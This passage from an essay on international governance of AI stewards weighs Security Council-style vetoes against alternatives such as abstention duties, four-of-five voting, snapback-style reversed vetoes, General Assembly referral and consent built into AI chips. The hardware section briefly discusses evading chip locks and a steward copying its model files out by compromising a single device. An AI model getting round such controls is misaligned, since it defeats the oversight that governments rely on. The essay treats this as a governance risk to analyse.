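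Gromyko was wrong about this, because a Soviet veto would have prevented the Council from punishing the Soviet Union for breaking the treaty. His complaint about suspicion was also weak, since a rule against violators applies to everyone, and a great power is the violator that other states most need to worry about.

Gromyko had a better argument about who would bear the risk. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Until then it could keep building them, and Gromyko told the Council that some people were using this production to put political pressure on other nations. The United States was offering to give up its veto, but it had the least to fear from losing it because no other state had a bomb with which to punish it.

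The two sides never agreed. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have approved the Commission's plan, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

The episode does not prove that a great power will reject a body that can punish it without its consent, because the Soviet government had many other reasons to refuse. It objected to foreign ownership of its atomic plants and to inspectors with free access to its territory, and it was already building a bomb. In March 1947, as Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* reports, Gromyko said unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs. An introduction to the Soviet documents, University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, concludes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov,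 did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

A plan that kept the veto would probably have failed too, perhaps more slowly and with less blame for Moscow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. They argue that the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 only because each was by then vulnerable to the other. If they are right, China's willingness to accept any AI treaty may depend less on the voting rule than on how far behind it would be when the treaty froze development.

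### What a vote can do to a great power

Dean Acheson, then undersecretary of state, had overseen the study on which Baruch based his plan. He and James Conant, president of Harvard, saw the plan mainly as a warning device. If a country threw out the inspectors or seized a plant, other governments would know at once that it was trying to build bombs, and could decide what to do while they still had time.

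Acheson wrote in his memoirs that Baruch's clause on punishment added nothing useful to the treaty. He argued that only the United States could have punished the Soviet Union, and only by war, so Moscow would see the clause as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance behind an American threat. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had conceded much of this in November 1945, when they warned in a declaration that no system of safeguards could by itself stop "a nation bent on aggression" from making atomic weapons. Baruch quoted the declaration in his own speech.

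States would have another way to respond. According to Kihss, the Commission noted in its report that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence in the Charter, which a veto cannot remove. Governments willing to fight would not need the Council's permission, and a Council vote would not make the others willing.

The political scientist Inis Claude turned this into a general defence of the veto in *Power and International Relations* (1962). He argued that the UN's founders never meant the Security Council to coerce a great power. They thought that if the great powers disagreed sharply, it was safer for the Council to be unable to act than for a majority to use it against one of them and start a world war. The veto works like a fuse, which cuts off the power to prevent a fire.

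Suppose nine members of a council without vetoes voted to end China's control of its national AI programme, and China refused to comply. The nine would have to either back down, which would weaken the council in every later case, or try to seize or destroy data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. If China had held a veto, it could have blocked the decision, and the nine would not have faced that choice.

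The fuse analogy works only if doing nothing is safe. Claude was writing about disputes that could stay frozen for years, as many did in the Cold War. If the steward's systems were improving quickly, and the other governments expected to lose control of their own affairs within a year, the deadlock might itself drive them to war.

He also argues as if a vote to remove had to lead to force. But foreign governments could instead cut off a company's supplies, and an AI company would be easier to cut off than South Africa was. Some governments might do so only if an international body had declared the company's mandate over, because the declaration would give them legal cover and spread the blame.

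In 2001 another political scientist, Erik Voeten, modelled how a state's ability to act without the Security Council, which he calls an outside option, affects bargaining within the Council. If a powerful state can credibly threaten to act alone or with its allies, a member that dislikes the action may let a compromise pass, because it would have no influence over action taken outside the Council.

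In a hypothetical case, Russia is the patron of an AI company in a small country. The possible outcomes run from 0, where the company keeps everything, to 10, where it loses all its computers. The United States wants 10, Russia wants 2, and each prefers outcomes closer to its own position. If the United States can act only through the council, Russia will veto anything above 4, because 4 is as far from its position as 0 is.

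Now suppose the United States could shut the company down alone, at a loss equal to 3 points on the line. It would reject any compromise below 7. Russia would prefer any compromise below 10 to the United States acting alone, so the two could agree on a point between 7 and 10, and the Russian veto would protect very little. But if acting alone meant a loss of more than 6 points, the United States would do better to accept 4, and Russia could safely ignore the threat.

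If the company were in China and China were the patron, the cost of acting alone would be far higher than 6, because it might include nuclear war. The United States could then get only what China would accept.

The voting rule would therefore change little if the steward were weak enough for one state to remove it alone, or if no one dared to act against its host. It would matter most in the cases in between, where other governments would act only with the council's approval. An American, British or French company that relied on foreign suppliers could be one of these cases.

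### Protecting a good steward

A council can vote to dismiss someone for doing the right thing. Suppose the director of a joint AI project refuses to let member governments use its systems to spy on their own citizens, and nine governments that want to do so vote to replace her with someone who will allow it. A veto held by one government that supported her would rightly keep her in office.

If each of the five permanent members is hostile to a good steward with probability 0.3, independently of the others, all five agree to dismiss her with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. The motion also needs the votes of at least four elected members. If they are equally likely to be hostile, the chance falls to about 0.09%.

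Even without vetoes, though, nine votes out of fifteen are hard to find when most members are not hostile.

| Chance that each member is hostile | Good steward dismissed, no vetoes | Good steward dismissed, five vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5% | 0.09% |
| 40% | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 30.4% | 2.6% |

At 30% hostility, five vetoes would prevent about 14 wrongful dismissals for every thousand unjustified motions. By the earlier estimate, they would also block about 410 of every thousand justified motions, even if the steward had no patron. These figures alone would favor the veto only if unjustified motions were nearly thirty times as common as justified ones, or if a wrongful dismissal were nearly thirty times as bad as blocking a justified one.

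A defender of the veto should reply that hostile governments rarely decide separately. If nine members form a bloc that turns against the steward 30% of the time, a council without vetoes dismisses her that often. If one of the other six has a veto and uses it, she always survives. The vetoes then prevent 300 wrongful dismissals in a thousand cases, which is much closer to the 410 justified removals they would block.

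Blocs of that size have existed. The Soviet Union faced one in the 1940s, and in recent decades the United States has often been nearly alone on Israel in the Council. Each could reasonably fear that a majority would judge a steward from its country by nationality.

The weight of the protection argument depends partly on whether the council's mistakes can be undone. A good director whom the council dismissed could get her job back if the bloc broke up, unless her successor had already handed over the systems or changed the rules. A bad steward who survived a vote could use the extra time to make the next vote ineffective. Since both mistakes might be permanent, the argument is strongest for a director who could do little harm by herself and weakest for a government or company that already has physical control of the AI.

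### A judge in its own cause

Another objection to the veto would stand even if vetoes produced good results. The AI steward is meant to act for everyone, but the five permanent members have only about a quarter of the world's population, and China accounts for most of that. Britain and France each have less than 1%, while neither India, the most populous country, nor any African country has a permanent seat. Most people would therefore have no government with the power to protect or block a steward, and any one of the five permanent members could overrule every other government.

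The veto also lets a government judge its own case when it is the steward, or when the steward works for it. Ordinary trust law would not let a trustee vote on his own removal. In 1971 the International Court of Justice considered it obvious that removing a trustee for misconduct could not depend on the trustee's consent. Warren Austin, the US representative at the UN, accepted a version of this principle in 1947 when he declined to veto changes to a trust his government was about to receive.

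A defender of the veto can answer that no available rule would treat the world's people equally. If each state had one vote, the smallest half of the UN's members could outvote the rest while representing well under a tenth of humanity. If votes followed population, India and China would have about 35% between them. Governments voting on a rival's steward aren't neutral either, because they may hope to gain its customers or chips. These are reasons for some scepticism about majorities, but not for giving the final word to the government with the largest stake.

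The better answer is that the people the council is meant to protect might accept the veto themselves. If the leading AI states would really refuse to join without one, a Kenyan or a Bolivian might prefer a council that can remove some bad stewards to no council at all. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane have similarly argued that a global institution can be legitimate without being fully democratic if it meets minimum moral standards and provides benefits that people could not otherwise get.

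It matters who makes this argument. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who reasons that children should be with their parents, that this child will not be returned unless the parents pay, and that they should therefore pay. A friend of the family could offer the same reasoning as good advice. It sounds different coming from the kidnapper, because he is the one making the second step true.

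A Kenyan diplomat could say in good faith that the great powers won't join without a veto and that Kenya should accept this. An American or Chinese diplomat who said the same would be describing a choice his own government could change. The other beneficiaries might be wise to accept the veto, but they would have no obligation to, and they would have good reason to keep looking for an arrangement that concedes less.

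## Could a different voting rule keep the great powers in without protecting their own stewards?

A government that accepted the veto to get the United States and China to join would still want to limit its drawbacks as much as possible. It could ask the council to bar a member with a stake in the steward from voting, to disregard a lone veto, or to let the steward's mandate lapse unless the council renews it. It could also ask for a way to bypass the council, or for AI chips that stop working without the members' consent. States have tried versions of most of these measures, but almost never to dismiss anyone.

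### Taking away the patron's vote

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. If a treaty applied this duty to a steward's patron and left the other four permanent members their vetoes, a justified removal would pass with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, under the odds used earlier. With the patron voting, the figure was 3%.

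The Council has almost stopped applying the rule. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) found only six members that had ever abstained in acknowledgement of it. Britain and France did so in 1946, in their dispute with Syria and Lebanon, though they refused to concede that a dispute existed. Britain abstained again in 1947, in disputes with Albania and Egypt. India and Pakistan were the most consistent, each abstaining on every vote about their conflict while on the Council in the early 1950s. Egypt abstained once in 1950. Argentina was the last to abstain, in June 1960, after Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires.

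Other members have seldom insisted on the rule. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution declaring that a referendum in Crimea, which Russian forces had occupied, could have no validity. The draft urged the parties to resolve "this dispute" through dialogue, which placed it under Chapter VI of the Charter, where the duty to abstain applies. According to *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017), no Council member said that Russia had to abstain. Australia alluded to the rule seven months later, and in 2016 Ukraine called for a clear procedure for applying it.

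Some lawyers now want to revive the duty. Trahan (2023), in *The Role of the UN Security Council & General Assembly*, suggested that states use it more after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Bhattacharjee (2026), in *The Judge Who Armed the War*, argues that the duty applied to a 2024 draft resolution on the civil war in Sudan, which Russia vetoed although the other fourteen members supported it.

Bhattacharjee first argues that the draft belonged under Chapter VI because it only urged the warring forces to stop and recommended mediation. Russia's own diplomat had complained that it bypassed Sudan's government, an objection that makes little sense under Chapter VII, where the Council can act without a government's consent. She then argues that Russia's involvement in the war made it a party. The first argument is fairly persuasive. The second is harder to establish because the two armies fighting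 the war were both Sudanese. Council members have discussed whether "party" covers a state that gives another substantial military and political support, or one with an "intimate connection" to the matter, but have not settled on a definition.

Even a strict reading of the duty to abstain would not cover the most important decisions. Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008) calls the duty "essentially worthless" because Chapter VI resolutions mostly ask the parties to settle their differences, so a party loses little by abstaining. A treaty on AI stewards would have to extend the duty to binding votes on removal.

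A rule that barred interested members from voting would also have to say who decides which members are interested. If the steward is an American company, the United States plainly has a stake. But Britain might run its health service on the company's models, and China might gain if the company lost its lead. If any connection disqualified a member, there might be nobody left to vote.

If the council decided by majority whether to disqualify a member from voting on a steward's removal, nine members could disqualify a good steward's only defender and then dismiss the steward. If it decided under its ordinary rule, the steward's patron could veto its own disqualification. The great powers claimed a similar right at San Francisco in 1945, when they declared that the veto would apply to the preliminary question of whether a matter was procedural.

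A better solution would be to define the interested state in the treaty, before anyone knows which steward will be in trouble. The definition could include the state that hosts the steward's headquarters or most of its computing power, and any state that owns part of it. A court or a small panel could check those facts. The definition would miss a government that had secretly received early access to the steward's models, but it would cover the host, which is usually the most important patron.

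An ally of the patron could still veto the removal. If Russia were as unwilling as China to remove a Chinese steward, the chance of removal with China abstaining would be 0.9³ × 0.05, or 3.6%, about the same as before.

### Ignoring a lone veto

Suppose instead that a motion needs nine votes and the support of any four permanent members. If the steward has one patron, a justified removal then passes 67% of the time. The other four all agree 66% of the time, and the rest comes from cases where the patron agrees and one of the others does not. If the steward has no patron, the chance of removal rises from 59% under the veto to 92%, because one permanent member can no longer block the motion alone.

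Good stewards lose some protection if removal needs the support of only four of the five permanent members instead of all five. If each permanent member is independently hostile with probability 0.3, at least four are hostile 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.24% for all five. If removal also requires nine votes in total, and the other members are each hostile with the same probability, the chance of a wrongful dismissal is about 0.5%.

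These odds assume that the patron is the only permanent member likely to oppose removal. If two permanent members each back removal with probability 0.05, the chance of removal falls from 67% to 7%. If the second is undecided, backing removal with probability 0.5, the chance is 39%.

A four-of-five rule would stop a single permanent member from blocking a draft, but great powers have often had a partner in opposing one. At least two permanent members voted against each of the eight vetoed drafts on Namibia, so all eight would still have failed. Russia and China vetoed the panel on Iran sanctions together in September 2026. The Sudan draft would have passed, since Russia opposed it alone.

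The same rule might therefore protect a Chinese steward better than an American one. China can often count on Russia, while the United States' most likely partner is Britain, which has not cast a veto since 1989. American negotiators would probably notice this. The rule also requires more than two veto-holders, because in the council of two that Scher and colleagues propose, overriding one member would mean letting the other decide alone.

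The most developed recent version comes from Henry Huiyao Wang, who heads the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank. In *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges* (2025), Wang proposes replacing the Council's ten elected seats with sixteen permanent seats without vetoes, so that every member of the G20 group of large economies has a seat. Fifteen of the 21 members, together with two-thirds of the General Assembly, could then override a single veto, but two vetoes would still block any resolution.

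His rule would curb lone American vetoes on Gaza and lone Russian vetoes on Ukraine, but not joint vetoes by Russia and China. It would also be a slow way to remove a steward, and at least 129 of the 193 UN members would have to vote against a great power that might be supplying their AI.

Other plans rely on restraint. In 2013 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily suspend the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and more than 120 states now support a code of conduct with a similar aim, but neither is binding. In October 2026 Russia's deputy representative at the UN, Anna Evstigneeva, objected to portraying the veto as a defect of the system, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported. Changing the Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members, so any of them can block an amendment that would remove its veto. A new treaty on AI could avoid amending the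 Charter, but it would still need the signatures of the leading AI states.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses weighted votes in place of formal vetoes. Its most important decisions, such as changes to members' shares, require 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block these decisions alone, while other members have to form a group to do so. But the Fund's Executive Board can end the managing director's tenure by a simple majority of the votes cast, and the United States cannot block that alone.

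An AI project could separate the two questions in the same way. A great power would keep its veto over limits on training, which protects its security, and give up the power to keep a director in office. This is probably the smallest concession to ask of it. Separating the questions would not help if the steward were a company or a government, because the great power's security would then depend on who the steward is.

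Large states would try to keep enough votes to block anything that mattered to them. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *Part III* of a study of AI chips with built-in rules that, without those votes, other states could write rules that throttle one country's chips or force it to share its technology. They add that states might accept this risk if each were unsure enough whether it would be the one outvoted. Governments would be least sure before anyone had a clear lead in AI.

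### Making the patron win the vote

Under a reversed veto, the council votes on whether an arrangement should continue, so one veto can end it. The best-known example is the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, without facing a Russian or Chinese veto. Paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231, in which the Security Council endorsed the deal, gave them a way to do this. UN News (2025) describes the steps for restoring sanctions.

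1. A participant notifies the Council that another has committed "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
2. Within thirty days, the Council votes on a draft that would keep the sanctions relief in place.
3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, the earlier sanctions return automatically.

Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the draft, provided that some participant had started the process.

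The United States tried first, notifying the Council in August 2020 that Iran was in breach. Most members replied that the United States was no longer a participant because it had left the agreement in 2018, and the Council did not act on the notice.

Britain, France and Germany, which had remained in the agreement, started the process on August 28, 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). The resolution, and with it the snapback, was due to expire on October 18. The three countries offered to support an extension if Iran resumed cooperation with international inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On September 9 Iran signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. France's representative later said Iran still would not disclose the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.

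South Korea, which held the Council's rotating presidency, put forward the required draft resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran. On September 19, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (UN Press, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal for six months, but their draft failed by the same margin (UN Press, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions were to return on the evening of September 27.

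Both drafts fell five votes short, so the no votes of Britain, France and the United States did not count as vetoes. The reversal still decided the outcome. The nine members who opposed the relief were just enough to pass a new sanctions resolution, but Russia or China would almost certainly have vetoed one.

Iran, Russia and China refused to accept the result. After the second vote the Russian representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Iran's foreign minister called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void". They argued, among other things, that the three European governments had bypassed the agreement's 35-day process for resolving disputes, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster. Britain's representative replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant.

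Members were still arguing after the deadline. In December 2025 they disagreed so much about the status of Resolution 2231 that Slovenia, then council president, left the regular briefing on it out of the month's programme, according to Security Council Report (2025). In September 2026 eleven members voted to keep the panel that monitored the sanctions. Pakistan and Somalia abstained, as Arab News' *Pakistan abstains as Russia, China veto UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* reports, and vetoes by Russia and China ended the panel. Those two countries consider the sanctions to have lapsed for good on October 18, 2025, while Britain considers them binding on every UN member, according to The National.

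The reversed veto gave governments that wanted sanctions a legal basis that an ordinary vote would have denied them, but it could not make other governments cooperate. Monitoring required a new decision to approve it, so Russia or China could again veto it.

### A steward on a fixed term

If a Chinese company's international mandate to run an AI system ended every two years unless the council renewed it, the United States, Britain, France or Russia could each end it by voting against renewal. A treaty could also copy the Iranian trigger, so that a complaint forces a renewal vote within thirty days instead of at the end of the term.

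Letting any one permanent member end a steward's mandate would make good stewards less secure. If each of the five members is independently hostile to the steward with probability 0.3, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them is.

A treaty can choose how many of the five permanent members must want a mandate to end, from one to five. The ordinary veto and the reversed veto are opposite ends of that scale. The table uses the same odds as before and leaves out the elected members.

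| Permanent members who must want the mandate to end | Bad steward with one patron removed | Good steward removed |
|---|---|---|
| Five (ordinary veto) | 3.3% | 0.24% |
| Four | 67% | 3.1% |
| Three | 95% | 16% |
| Two | 99.6% | 47% |
| One (reversed veto) | Over 99.9% | 83% |

Lowering the requirement from five votes to four gains most of the protection against bad stewards with little downside. Lowering it from four to three adds 28 percentage points more protection but makes wrongful removal five times as likely. It would also let the United States, Britain and France end any mandate alone, which China is unlikely to accept. The percentages depend on the assumed odds, but the large gain from the first step should survive most changes to the other numbers, because it comes from stopping one loyal patron among the five from blocking removal.

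A renewal vote can also fail when nobody objects to the officeholder. A Russian veto on October 30, 2026 closed the UN mission in Western Sahara after 35 years. Gaston, in *Beyond the Veto*, notes that the American draft would have kept a mission there for another year under a new name, while a rival Russian draft would have renewed the existing mandate. The drafts differed over whether Morocco's plan for the territory should be the only basis for negotiations.

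An AI director could lose her job the same way if Washington attached a demand about chip exports to her renewal and Beijing vetoed the motion. The Iranian procedure suggests a remedy. According to Security Council Report, the draft of September 19 had a single operative paragraph, which dealt only with the old sanctions resolutions. A treaty could fix the wording of every renewal motion in advance, so that members could vote only on whether the director stays.

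The treaty should also state who can complain and whether they must try other remedies first, because Russia and China attacked the Iran snapback on both points. The power to complain should last as long as the steward has the AI. If it expired on a fixed date, as the snapback did, a steward could wait for it to lapse.

### Sending the question to the General Assembly

In November 1950, after Soviet vetoes kept the Security Council from acting on the Korean War, the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. If a veto blocks the Council from acting against a threat to peace, the resolution lets the Assembly take up the matter and recommend measures to UN members, including the use of force. An emergency session can begin within 24 hours. The Council can call one by a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto, and a majority of UN members can request one.

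The procedure had its greatest success against two permanent members, Britain and France. In 1956 they invaded Egypt with Israel to seize control of the Suez Canal and vetoed the Council's attempts to stop them. The Council sent the matter to the Assembly over their objections. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force, and by the end of the year the British and French troops had left.

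Wang treats Suez as proof that the UN can bypass a deadlocked Council, but Britain gave way largely because the United States refused to help it defend the pound until it did. The Assembly's vote gave Washington and others a common demand, and American financial pressure made that demand effective. An Assembly vote against a British AI steward might succeed if the United States backed it, but a vote against an American or Chinese steward would have no equivalent support.

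Namibia is a closer precedent for removal. In September 1981, less than five months after Britain, France and the United States had vetoed four draft resolutions on sanctions, the Assembly met in emergency session and urged all states to impose sanctions on South Africa and cut their dealings with it. The Assembly's call did not bind South Africa's patrons, and South Africa stayed in Namibia for more than eight more years.

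The Assembly has met on Ukraine under the same procedure since 2022. In March 2022, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw. On February 24, 2026, a resolution on the war received 107 votes in favor, 12 against and 51 abstentions, according to the Iranian agency Mehr News' *UNGA resolution on Ukraine fails to promote lasting peace* (2026). The United States abstained. The two texts differed, so the drop is not an exact measure of lost support, but it suggests that a coalition against a great power can shrink before that power gives in.

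Since April 2022, the Assembly has held a debate after each veto, under a resolution it adopted without a vote, but these debates leave the veto in force. Gaston wants the Assembly to go further and use its own authority to preserve the monitoring and liaison work of missions such as the one in Western Sahara. For AI, the Assembly could take on inspectors whose mandate a patron had vetoed. They could work only where governments let them in, so they might learn a lot about a joint project with sites in several countries but very little about a national programme.

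A treaty on AI could give a wider body more power than the Assembly has. For example, it could let all its parties dismiss a steward by a two-thirds vote after a veto, and no patron could block that alone. But if every UN member joined, 129 states would be enough, and the 129 smallest have roughly a tenth of the world's population. The United States and China would therefore be unlikely to sign.

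The great powers might accept a milder rule, under which a two-thirds vote would leave the steward in place but release other parties from any duty to trade with it. Governments willing to cut off chips or contracts could then do so without breaking the treaty. The host's losses would depend on how many joined in.

### Putting consent into the chips

Whichever voting rule is used, someone has to enforce the decisions. Onni Aarne and James Petrie describe a way to build some of the enforcement into AI chips, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each chip would carry a second processor, protected against tampering, that checks whether the chip's work complies with a set of rules. FlexHEGs are still a proposal, though companies already sell simpler security modules.

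A group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would issue the rules. The manufacturer would build each approver's public key, which verifies its digital signature, into the chip. The chip would accept new rules only if every approver had signed them. Each set of rules would expire, perhaps after three months. If no new version had arrived by then, the chip would lock or fall back to a stricter basic set.

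A single approver could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. To prevent that, a majority of approvers could extend the existing rules. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is imperfect. With three approvers, two could refuse an extension to extract concessions from the third. Or an approver could agree to stricter rules but secretly sign an extension of the old ones and keep using them in some of its data centres.

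The arrangement would not by itself remove a steward that one of the approvers protects. Suppose four approvers want new rules that shut down a reckless company's chips, and the fifth, which hosts the company, refuses to sign. The other four can let the current rules expire, but that would lock everyone's chips, including their own.

Aarne and Petrie also consider operating licences, which could be granted to or withheld from particular devices. In their version, a licence signed by any one of the major states would be enough, so disabling anyone's chips would effectively require all of them to agree. They choose this to prevent abuse, but as a way to remove stewards it would recreate the veto, since a patron could keep its client's chips running with one signature.

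A council could instead require two of five approvers to sign a licence. Then a lone patron could not keep a bad steward's chips working, and four hostile approvers would have to withhold their signatures to stop a good steward's chips. This has the same effect as the four-of-five rule, with the advantage that the chips would stop working when the licence ran out, without anyone having to enter a building.

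The basic rule set could make removal less destructive. If hospitals in forty countries relied on the steward's models, locking every chip would hurt the people the council was trying to protect. Chips could instead revert to a state in which they run models the approvers had already cleared but cannot train new ones. A removed steward would immediately lose the ability to build more powerful systems, and a successor could take over the services later. But Aarne and Petrie expect a basic rule set to be very difficult to build into early versions.

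A host determined to resist might use a stock of older chips without the processor, make new ones secretly, or find a way to disable the locks. The study suggests that inspectors from rival blocs watch the factories and that testers examine a random sample of devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of a thousand compromised devices. A steward that only needed to copy its model files out of the system might have to compromise only one device.

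Aarne and Petrie also model whether a great power would break such an agreement. Keeping to it is worth 1 to each of two rivals. If one breaks it, both race. A catastrophe, with probability *d*, is worth 0 to both, as is losing the race. Winning is worth *W*, and the state that breaks the agreement wins with probability *p* if there is no catastrophe. Breaking it doesn't pay as long as

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

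If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state gains by cheating only if it is at least 74% sure of winning. If winning is worth 2, the figure drops to 56%. The model assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. If losers kept much of what they had, cheating would be less risky and the agreement less stable than in the model.

If one state found a way around the locks on its chips, its rivals would still be bound until they could disable their own, so *p* would be higher than under an agreement that only monitored what each side did. That state could even refuse to renew the others' rules. For these reasons, according to the study, an agreement based on monitoring would probably be more stable than one based on locks. However, monitoring leaves removal to pressure from other governments, as happened with South Africa.

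### How the repairs compare

The percentages in the table use the earlier odds for the five permanent members.

| Repair | Can a patron block removal? | Can a hostile group remove a good steward? | Would the host state comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested member abstains | Not alone, but an ally with a veto can | Only if the other four permanent members all agree (0.8%) | Doubtful, since it would probably dispute its own disqualification |
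| Four of five permanent members | Not alone, but two can | Yes, if four agree (3.1%) | More likely than now, with four great powers against it |
| Reversed veto | No | Yes, one hostile member is enough (83%) | Iran, Russia and China refused in 2025 |
| Transfer to a wider body | No | Yes, by two-thirds of states | Seldom, unless a stronger state applies pressure |
| Consent built into chips | Yes, if its signature alone keeps the chips running | Depends on how many signatures a licence needs | Matters less, until it has chips without locks |

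The great powers have accepted rules like these mainly when they expected to use them on other countries. Russia and China voted for Resolution 2231, which took away their power to block the return of sanctions on Iran but gave no country a comparable power over them. The duty to abstain does apply to the permanent members, but they have let it fall into disuse. They would give up less power under a four-of-five rule than under most of the other rules, since each could keep its steward with the help of one reliable ally among the other four. The rule would therefore work worst against the powers with the most reliable allies.
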